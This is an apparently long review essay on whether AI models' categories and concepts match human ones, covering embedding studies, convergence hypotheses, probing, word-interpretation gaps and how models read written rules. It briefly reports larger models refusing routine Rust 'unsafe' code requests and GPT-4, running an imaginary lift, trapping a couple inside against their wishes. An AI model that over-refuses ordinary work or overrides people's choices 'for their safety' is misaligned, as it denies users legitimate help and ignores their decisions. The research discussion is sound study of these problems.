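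These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because Shani and colleagues used the layer of each model that agreed best with the human categories. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input layer alone, but the detailed scores in their appendix are all below 0.30. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact level of agreement.

The researchers next tested whether the models capture how typical an item is of its category. If a model's embeddings reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers ranked items by their cosine similarity to the category name and correlated this ranking with people's typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Most of the correlations were below 0.2. On the three datasets, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.12, 0.16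 and 0.16. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44.

Those figures come from the input layer, where a large model has looked up the pieces of a word but not yet processed them. In most models, the layer that best separated categories matched human typicality judgments even less closely than the input layer did. For BERT, the correlation on the smallest dataset fell from 0.38 to −0.12. The correlations were also weak when the researchers repeated the test with machine translations into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

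The low correlations show that the distance between two words in these embeddings is a poor guide to typicality, but the models may still contain the information. SigLIP's agreement with people rose from 44% with raw similarities to 62% after a reweighting. Shani and colleagues used raw cosine similarity, which depends on everything in an embedding, including grammar, spelling and how common a word is. A model could therefore represent the difference between a robin and a penguin with little effect on this measure.

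### Do models compress better than people?

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve more meaning. They base it on a score for any way of dividing n items into groups, where lower is better:

L = [ log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c ] + β · (1/n) Σ |eᵢ − ē_c|²

The first part is the complexity in bits, where n_c is the number of items in group c. It is highest when every item has its own group. The second part, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding eᵢ and the average embedding ē_c of its group. The researchers set β, the weight of the distortion, to 1.

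Suppose a model's embeddings are single numbers, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5, trout at 6, salmon at 7 and cod at 8. The penguin is near the fish because texts about both mention the sea. People would divide the six into three birds and three fish. The complexity is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, or 1 bit. The birds average 2 and the fish 7, so the distortion is

(4 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 2.667

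and L is 3.667. With two clusters, k-means would put robin and sparrow in one and everything else in the other. The complexity is now 0.918 and the distortion 0.917, so L is 1.835. By this measure the second grouping is twice as good, although it counts a penguin as a fish.

The result depends on whether the distances come from the model or from people. If the penguin were at 2, as it might be in a space based on people's judgments, the human grouping would score 1.667 and the other one 4.460. Shani and colleagues define distortion only for embeddings, so they judge the human categories by distances in a model's space. They also produce the competing groups with k-means, which works by reducing this same distortion. K-means ignores the complexity term and doesn't always find the best solution, so its groups aren't certain to score better than the human categories, but the method gives them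 a large advantage.

The lower scores therefore show that human categories are not the tightest clusters in these embeddings, which already follows from an agreement of 0.55. They are little evidence of how efficiently people compress information. A fairer test would score both groupings twice, once with the model's distances and once with distances from human similarity judgments. A low score also doesn't seem to make a model more or less capable. Among 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and results on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning.

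### What models answer when asked

For both pictures and words, models' groupings match people's reasonably well on which things belong under the same everyday name. Their embeddings match human judgments much less reliably on how broad categories relate to one another and which members are typical. But most people who use a language model ask it questions and never see its embeddings, and its answers may draw on information that simple distances between embeddings don't capture.

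*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models on abstract concepts such as justice and theory. It repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for a word. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, or creativity. In the first experiment, the researchers sorted the answers into four types: things one can sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. They then checked whether models and people gave the same types of answer for the same words.

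No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.26 and 0.30. They gave many more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

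The 0.97 is a demanding standard because it is the agreement between the averages of two groups. One person's answers would agree with a group average much less closely, so this ceiling is not like the one in the AligNet test. The original participants in the first experiment answered in German, while the models worked from English translations. But the second experiment, which used different words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. A language model did the sorting, which might have favoured the people or the models, so the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand and found that the correlations hardly changed.

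The models did much better when the researchers told them which qualities to judge. In a third experiment, people rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word is connected with colour or touch. The best models came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better than smaller ones. So the models can judge how emotional or physical a concept is, but they weight those qualities differently from people when nobody mentions them.

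Typicality may work the same way. A model whose embeddings place "penguin" and "robin" equally close to "bird" might still rate the penguin as the worse example if asked. Neither study tested this, since Shani and colleagues measured typicality only through embeddings and Chlapanis and colleagues did not ask about it. The difference matters because most requests don't ask for ratings. Someone who asks for a poem about justice leaves the model to decide which parts of the concept to include. Judging by the listing experiments, it will tend to choose related words where a person would choose feelings.

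## Whether better models will come to share human categories

The differences described so far were found in particular models, and later models may not have them. Many researchers expect models' categories to move towards human ones on their own as the models improve. If they are right, category divergence is a temporary problem.

The argument for convergence has four steps. The world has a statistical structure, in which some things regularly occur together and others don't. A model that predicts its data well has to learn that structure. Human categories follow the same structure. So as models get better at prediction, their categories will become more like ours.

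### Three versions of the argument

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the reality that casts them. They give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions.

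John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, included people in the claim when he set out his natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in 2021. He proposed that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. He also proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as "tree" and "car", and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth says the hypothesis still needs testing.

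Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject a view they call "automatic convergence", which holds that further scaling will close the remaining gap between human and machine concepts. The argument for this view is that the overlap grew as language models progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poems and code.

### Structure in the world

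Wentworth's clearest example is a box of bouncing balls. Listing every position and speed takes many numbers, but small uncertainties grow so quickly that the list soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box still help. Similarly, a gear has many atoms, but its angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.

Few people dispute that short summaries predict a lot about physical systems. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed to the social sciences as an exception, where such summaries predict much less. That matters for specification because many requests concern social matters such as fairness or politeness.

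### What a good predictor has to learn

Huh and colleagues prove that learners converge in an idealized world where each event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. A contrastive learner in this world has to distinguish events that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it succeeds, its embeddings f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose gulls and waves each have a probability of 1%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 0.01% of the time. If they in fact do so 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. Replacing every image with its caption changes none of these probabilities, so a learner that sees only images and one that sees only text end up with the same similarities.

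The proof fails when one caption fits many images, as "a gull on a beach" does. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that representations of images and text can then converge only as far as their shared information allows. The proof also concerns similarities, not categories, so two learners with identical similarities can still draw the boundary of "gull" in different places.

Nor do equal predictions guarantee equal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when they do. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has it only if her latent meets two conditions:

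- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two distant parts of the gas. The temperature can be measured from either part, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about the molecules in one part by examining those in the other. The bias of a coin meets only the mediation condition. Two batches of 1,000 flips are independent given the bias, but neither batch determines the bias exactly.

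The theorem holds even with small errors, but latents of this kind do not always exist, and "justice" or "vegetarian" probably would not qualify. Its guarantee is also limited, because the proof explicitly allows Bob's latent to be a record of every molecule in one part of the gas. Someone could calculate the temperature from that record, but Bob may never do so.

### How alike different models are

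Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models the captions. They listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in both sets of embeddings and scored the average share of neighbours that appeared on both lists. The score rose with the ability of the language model but only reached 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Choosing neighbours at random would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

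Four studies in 2026 re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more similar by chance. Their embeddings contain more numbers, which inflates some measures on small samples, and they have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and recalculated the best match many times. They took the level c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and used

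corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0.5 falls to 0.17 if c is 0.4. They applied this to 204 pairs of models. For a measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near which, but not on the distances.

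In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the evidence that vision and language models share neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, two items may be neighbours because nothing closer is available. Among millions, a vision model given a photograph of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for shared neighbours between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score across media held steady only when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection.

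They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend if one measures their ability with reasoning tests, though the trend partly continues on tests closer to text prediction. Longer captions brought the two media closer, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure. However, some of the disagreement in their results lies in how the classes relate to one another, as it did between models and people before the AligNet training. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between vision and language models on the order of similarities was 77% to 85% of the agreement between two vision models. Across all the images, it was only 51% to 58%.

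In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the overall layout of items in different models' spaces. They connected all the items in each space with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but this trend flattened as they required link lengths to match more closely.

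Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree because some of their tests are stricter than others, so the same two models can pass one test and fail another. They found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so counting links adds little to counting neighbours. They also showed that correcting a best match over many layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore an open question whether models are converging on more than neighbourhoods.

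The best-supported finding is that models increasingly agree on which things are roughly close to each other. With that much agreement, two models can both place a penguin among the birds, but they could still disagree about how far it is from the robin, and so about how typical a bird it is.

### Agreement with people

None of these comparisons includes a person. Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they have more in common than the world they describe. They learn from overlapping collections of web pages and photographs. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs, both of which could also make models alike. In the word-listing experiments of Chlapanis and colleagues, language models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

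*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structures do not settle what they represent. Suppose a model groups photographs of cows with photographs of horses taken at dusk. The group could represent "cow", with the horses included by mistake, or it could represent "cow or horse at dusk", with no mistakes. Finding the same group in a second model doesn't show which description is right.

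*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to people, predicting that if scale and ability push models towards a representation that brains share, they should also make models more like brains. The odd-one-out comparisons give this prediction little support, since models that were better at recognizing objects agreed with people barely more than weaker models did.

The evidence on colour is more favourable. Earlier work found that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and that larger models do so more closely. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement from which colours occur together in photographs. But colour may be an unusually easy case, because engineers design cameras to match human colour vision, so photographs already reflect how people see.

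Human categories also depend on what people want to do. Readers of Wentworth's post gave several examples. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land. After the aeroplane was invented, this would have let landowners ban flights, so the legal category changed. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a journey by the position of a third island, which may be imaginary. Some anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge, because their own idea of navigation did not include such an island. Another reader expected "tree" to be a natural concept but thought that "justice" depends partly on human social instincts, which a machine would have no reason to share.

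Wentworth replied that minds need not use every natural abstraction. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, with no two of them almost the same, so two people who both have a concept of snow must have the same one. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. His claim is weaker than the conclusion that better models will share our categories, because a model could use a different selection of natural abstractions. One reader accepted that useful abstractions exist but did not accept that there is only one natural set of them.

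### Features that people cannot see

Some predictive patterns are invisible to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed photographs so slightly that a dog still looked like a dog, but a network classified it as a cat, and then they labelled the photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks wrongly labelled throughout. Yet a new network trained only on this set recognized cats in ordinary photographs far more often than chance.

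The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. These features are a problem for the step from predictive structure to human categories, since they predict the labels people chose even though people don't use them to choose labels.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether such features are real patterns that humans can't perceive or artefacts of how networks process images. A lens flare is a similar artefact of cameras. It carries information about the light but is not an object in the scene. If non-robust features are artefacts, networks with a different design may not have them, and the convergence argument still stands. If they are real, better predictors should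 keep using them. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that the features are not random noise in the training set, because they also worked on new photographs, but it doesn't show which of Buckner's two possibilities is right.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that people can tell apart but a model cannot distinguish. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until its activations in one layer of a model matched those of a natural image, and did the same with sounds. The results are called metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour. Metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognizable to people, whether or not the model had learned from labels.

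If a model had the human category "dog", every image it treated as identical to a photograph of a dog should look like a dog to people. But people often can't recognize a model's metamers, the images it treats as identical to a given photograph. A defender of convergence can reply that nobody meets such images in ordinary life. Other models often failed to recognize the metamers too, so part of the problem is specific to each model and might fade as models converge. Changing the models made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but no change removed the difference.

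### Concepts from chess

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once models surpass people, because a machine that can do what people can't probably has concepts that people lack. They cite move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in a game it won against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the idea behind it is still unclear.

People can sometimes learn such concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe how Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. These were some of the best players alive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the concepts. It also doesn't show that AlphaZero lacked human concepts, since a model can gain new categories while keeping the old ones.

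*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) tested whether a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead retains human chess concepts in its layers. The researchers used positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre, and trained classifiers, called probes, to recognize these concepts from the activations in four of the network's 18 layers. Probes on the early layers reached up to 85% accuracy, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

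Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move, but there are milder explanations. Early layers are close to the input, so a probe may be working out the concept from the board itself. Late layers only need to contain what helps to evaluate a move, and a human player who says "knight to e5" also leaves out the reasons for the move. The most flexible probe, which used the activations for the whole position, did worst, at 57% to 67% on ordinary chess. This suggests that the probes had too few examples to learn from.

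Accuracy also fell in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess recognized knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, 84% of the time in ordinary chess and 72% in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns the network memorized, but the probe could also have learned a shortcut that works only in ordinary positions. A probe measures whether someone can read a concept from the activations, and the network may choose its moves without using that concept.

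### Containing a category and using it

The convergence argument conflates whether a model contains a human category with whether it uses that category. A model contains a category if someone can recover it from the model's internal state, and uses it if the model applies it by default when it gets a request.

How fully a model contains a human category depends on how much work it takes to get the category out. In a weak sense, even the pixels of a photograph contain the category "dog", just as Bob's record of molecules contains the temperature. Success with a linear classifier fitted to 50 examples is much better evidence that a model contains the category than success with a large network trained on a million, because the large network could have learned the category by itself.

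By this standard, models often encode information that they don't use. AlexNet encoded shape but classified images by texture. SigLIP matched human answers much better after reweighting, though finding the weights required a large set of those answers.

Language models show a similar gap in their behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, match human behaviour more closely with each generation. This fits the convergence argument. But post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes its behaviour less like people's. One proposed reason is that base models imitate the heuristics people rely on, and training for correct reasoning then overwrites those heuristics.

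*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares different kinds of training more directly, by starting each from the same model. Training on human behaviour made the model more human-like, while training on human preferences could make it less so. The study suggests that preference training may mask what the base model can do. Both studies measured general behaviour rather than categories, and a less human answer is sometimes a better one. Still, they show that a model's default behaviour can become less human-like even as the underlying model gets better at imitating people.

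A specification depends on the categories a system uses by default. Suppose a warehouse manager tells a sorting system to set aside everything fragile. When asked, the system correctly says that vases are fragile and pillows are not. But nearly every fragile item in its training came in a box with a printed warning, so it sorts by the warning and doesn't set aside a vase in a plain box.

If 1,000 of the system's categories fit an instruction, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out the intended one, provided each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates (log₂ 1,000 is about 10). However, a vase in a marked box fits both "fragile" and "marked as fragile", so no number of such examples can separate the two. A vase in a plain box would separate them, but a manager who has never thought of the second category has no reason to show the system one.

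Better prediction does not remove this difficulty. "Fragile" and "marked as fragile" are different categories that both help predict what happens in a warehouse, so a better model is more likely to contain both. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete doesn't help either, because it rules out near-copies of a category, which these two are not.

A model that predicts people well may also be able to work out which category the manager has in mind, as a new employee would without being told, and better models are probably better at this. Defenders of convergence can point to this ability, but a model that infers the manager's meaning won't necessarily act on it. If sorting by the warning earned the same reward in training as sorting by fragility, the training gave even a very capable model no reason to prefer what the manager meant.

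## How instructions come to be misread

The system misreads one word in the warehouse manager's instruction, "fragile", and sorts by the printed warning. Because a language model stores no definitions to look up, researchers have to infer the category it attaches to a word from how that word affects the output.

### From a word to a category

A language model splits an instruction into tokens and replaces each one with a stored vector, its word embedding. The layers of the network then combine these vectors, so "light" gets different vectors in "a light lunch" and "a light switch". Adding "enthusiastic" to a request for an article about cats changes the model's next-token probabilities, and so which articles it is likely to write. The articles it then writes are in effect its category "enthusiastic article".

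Instructions can be misread in at least three ways. A word may cover different cases for the model than for the user. The form of a sentence may affect the model's answer more than its meaning does. Or the user may have a concept with no close counterpart in the model, so no existing word quite conveys it.

### Words with side effects

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, searched for words whose effect on a model differs from what people expect. They had the model write texts with a word w in the prompt, then calculated how the embedding of a plain prompt would have to change to make those texts more likely:

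e(w) = ∇ ln p(text written with w | plain prompt)

For each word, the direction of change that raises the probability fastest, written ∇, was averaged over 100 prompts. Two words counted as having similar effects on the model if their directions had a high cosine similarity, at least 0.98 for Llama 3 8B. Three human annotators then judged whether a request for one quality should also produce the other. A pair counted as a clash if the words had similar effects on the model and all three annotators found the link unexpected.

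The clashes predicted how the model behaved on actual prompts. When Jones and colleagues asked Llama 3 to write enthusiastic texts, the results were more dishonest than the plain versions 97% of the time. When they asked it to edit texts to make them humorous, the texts became more demeaning every time. Of the pairs that the method found for Llama 3 with requests to write texts, 23% had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. None of the pairs that the researchers chose from human judgments alone reached that rate.

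"More dishonest" here means more dishonest than a plain text, so an article that merely leaves out the drawbacks of cats could qualify. The annotators judged pairs of words, not texts written by people, and a person asked for enthusiasm might leave out the drawbacks too. The study shows that what users get differs from what they expect, but not that a human writer would have met their expectations.

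Both models in that study were small, but larger models aren't always better at this. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. The keyword "unsafe" marks code for which the compiler relaxes some of its checks, and using it is routine. The larger models refused the request, while smaller ones recognized it as harmless. The paper suggests that extra safety training made the larger models refuse too broadly. A model that refused might still explain the keyword correctly if asked.

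### The word "lack"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a model a new word with a known effect and asked it what the word meant.

Researchers added one token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and froze everything else in the network. The new token's embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They then put the token into requests of the form "Give me a … answer" and paired each request with a one-sentence answer and the model's usual long answer. Training adjusted the new embedding to make the short answer more likely, both on its own and relative to the long one. Because the rest of the model was frozen, the new word could affect answers only by drawing on what the model already contained.

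The researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word, and one of them was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions shortened Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave little more than the names of three ingredients.

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for such words, which seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. The transfer to Gemini shows that the effect isn't limited to one network, although both models come from Google. "Lack" is also not completely opaque to people, who might guess that a "lack answer" has something missing.

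Putting the model's own description in place of the new word, to see whether it has the same effect, is called plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance from the model's normal behaviour to the training examples that the description covers:

score = (normal − result) / (normal − training examples)

The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The researchers ran the full test on seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers. On average, the trained words scored 92%, the first synonym the model offered scored 25%, and longer descriptions scored 83%. The researchers produced these descriptions by asking Gemma twelve questions about each word and having Gemini condense the replies into one instruction. The description of wrong answers had a stronger effect than the trained word, but the description of a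 word that made the model overuse "like" scored only 32%.

Some of the synonyms look like leftovers from the words the embeddings started from. The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unrivaled" and "unique". A model's list of synonyms is therefore poor evidence of what training added to the word. But the synonyms did change the answers. Asking for a "precise" answer cut the average length from 787 words to about 450, which a user who wanted precision may not have expected.

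### When the form of a sentence decides the answer

A model can also respond to the pattern of a sentence and mostly ignore the words in it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with five variants of each prompt, using "Where is Paris located?" as an example. The first variant keeps the exact wording, and the second uses synonyms ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?"). The third keeps the pattern but substitutes a word with an opposing sense ("Where is Paris undefined?"). The fourth, a disfluent variant, fills the same pattern with random words ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?"), and the fifth is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the pattern. A model that goes by meaning should answer "France" only to the exact wording, the synonyms and the paraphrase.

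Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own fixed pattern of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, took forms like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". In the cross-domain test, they put one kind of fact into the pattern for another, such as a fact about a country into the pattern for genres. The table gives the percentage of correct completions for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (13 billion).

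| Prompt | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

Substituting antonyms made almost no difference when the sentence kept its usual pattern, so the models hardly used the meaning of the words between "Paris" and "France". The larger model lost more than half of its accuracy when the pattern was new, even if the sentence still made sense. But random words also disrupted the answers, so the memorable example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical.

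The design of the training set explains part of the result. The researchers wrote every sentence to express only that two things are associated. If a sentence links Marie Curie with something, the missing word could be her birthplace, her occupation or a prize. Often only the sentence pattern indicated which was wanted, so a model that relied on the pattern had learned correctly from the data. The experiment shows that models can attach a subject to a sentence pattern, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training makes them do so.

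A second experiment used existing instruction data. The researchers replaced words with synonyms in prompts that asked models to classify the sentiment of tweets. They counted a combination of tweet and prompt pattern as in-domain if the model had got it right with the exact wording, and as cross-domain if it had got it wrong. With the reworded prompts, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. Some of the gap results from this way of sorting, since a combination that was hard for any reason would probably stay hard after rewording. The researchers could confirm only for OLMo that the model had trained on this data, and they tested no reasoning models.

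### When user and model have different concepts

Some misreadings persist even if the model handles every word and sentence correctly. In one example, Alice buys her coffee at a fast-food place because she thinks the way to the bakery is locked. An observer who knows the way is open may wrongly conclude that she prefers the fast-food place. A model can misread an instruction in the same way, because an instruction, like Alice's route, is evidence of what a person wants.

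The standard method of inverse reinforcement learning calculates how probable a set of values R is, given a person's route ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To work out P(ζ | R), it assumes that the person plans with the true map of the town. Rane and colleagues instead infer the values together with the map T̃ that the person has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On one, an open street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through the unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she believes she can reach both, and that the observer starts with no opinion about her taste.

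An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked building calculates:

- prefers the bakery: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024
- prefers fast food: 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451

The probability that she prefers fast food is 0.0451 / 0.0475, or 95%. Every further trip past the closed courtyard multiplies the odds in favour of fast food by 19, so more data make the mistake worse.

A second observer thinks it equally likely that Alice believes the building is locked. If she does, she would go to the fast-food place on both of those trips whatever she preferred, so only the trip with the open street is evidence of her preference. Under this belief, her choices have probability 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers fast food. The probability that she prefers the bakery is then (0.0024 + 0.95) / (0.0024 + 0.0451 + 0.95 + 0.05), or 91%. If Alice later asks an assistant to order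 "the kind of coffee I like", only the second observer's conclusion leads to the right shop.

People find this inference harder than the comparison with the algorithm might suggest. In the mazes, at least 98% of participants identified the walker's preference in the three easier situations, but only 70% did in the one that matches Alice's. This was despite instructions warning them that walkers might overlook the shortcuts. The algorithm also had help, since the researchers supplied the two possible ways of understanding the maze. The method can choose between candidate concepts only after someone has thought of them, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might or might not take into account.

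### Written rules as long instructions

Developers also instruct models through long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written rules, and its judgments become training data. How the judging model interprets a word like "harm" can therefore shape how the trained model behaves.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm. The model knew that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who didn't know this asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It counted infection as harm and gave less weight to confinement, until the researchers told it that some time had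 passed.

In a study by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether responses from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. The models generally read rules broadly, but most read a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" more narrowly. "Harm" can mean only physical injury, or it can include hurt feelings and damaged reputations. The models disagreed in more than 85% of cases on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This is probably partly because many conversations have nothing to do with the rule. It's unclear, for example, whether a recipe for soup complies.

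Longer rules can also leave room for different readings. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full Model Spec and had them judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude judged it inaccurate because it omitted established theories. They disagreed over whether "factual" covers omissions, as people might too. The researchers designed the requests to bring values into conflict, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

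Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), when two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, while repeated runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. So different models disagreed about 28% of the time, but the differences between them account for only about 8 percentage points of that.

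People also disagree about written rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave three people and three leading models the same detailed definitions of harmful content. For nonviolent crime, the people disagreed with one another on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84. The gap was much smaller for harassment (43 against 38) and hate speech (23 against 14). The people often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, although they could apply several labels. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the definitions excluded.

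Models can apply a written definition more consistently than people do. But this consistency doesn't show that they apply it as its author intended, because models with similar training may share a misreading.

### Definitions and rewording

The most direct remedy is to write down what a word covers. Berlin and Swanda compared paragraph-length definitions with documents that list required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to over 300 lines. Using it instead of the short definition reduced disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 real conversations. The gain came from explicit rulings on cases such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI.

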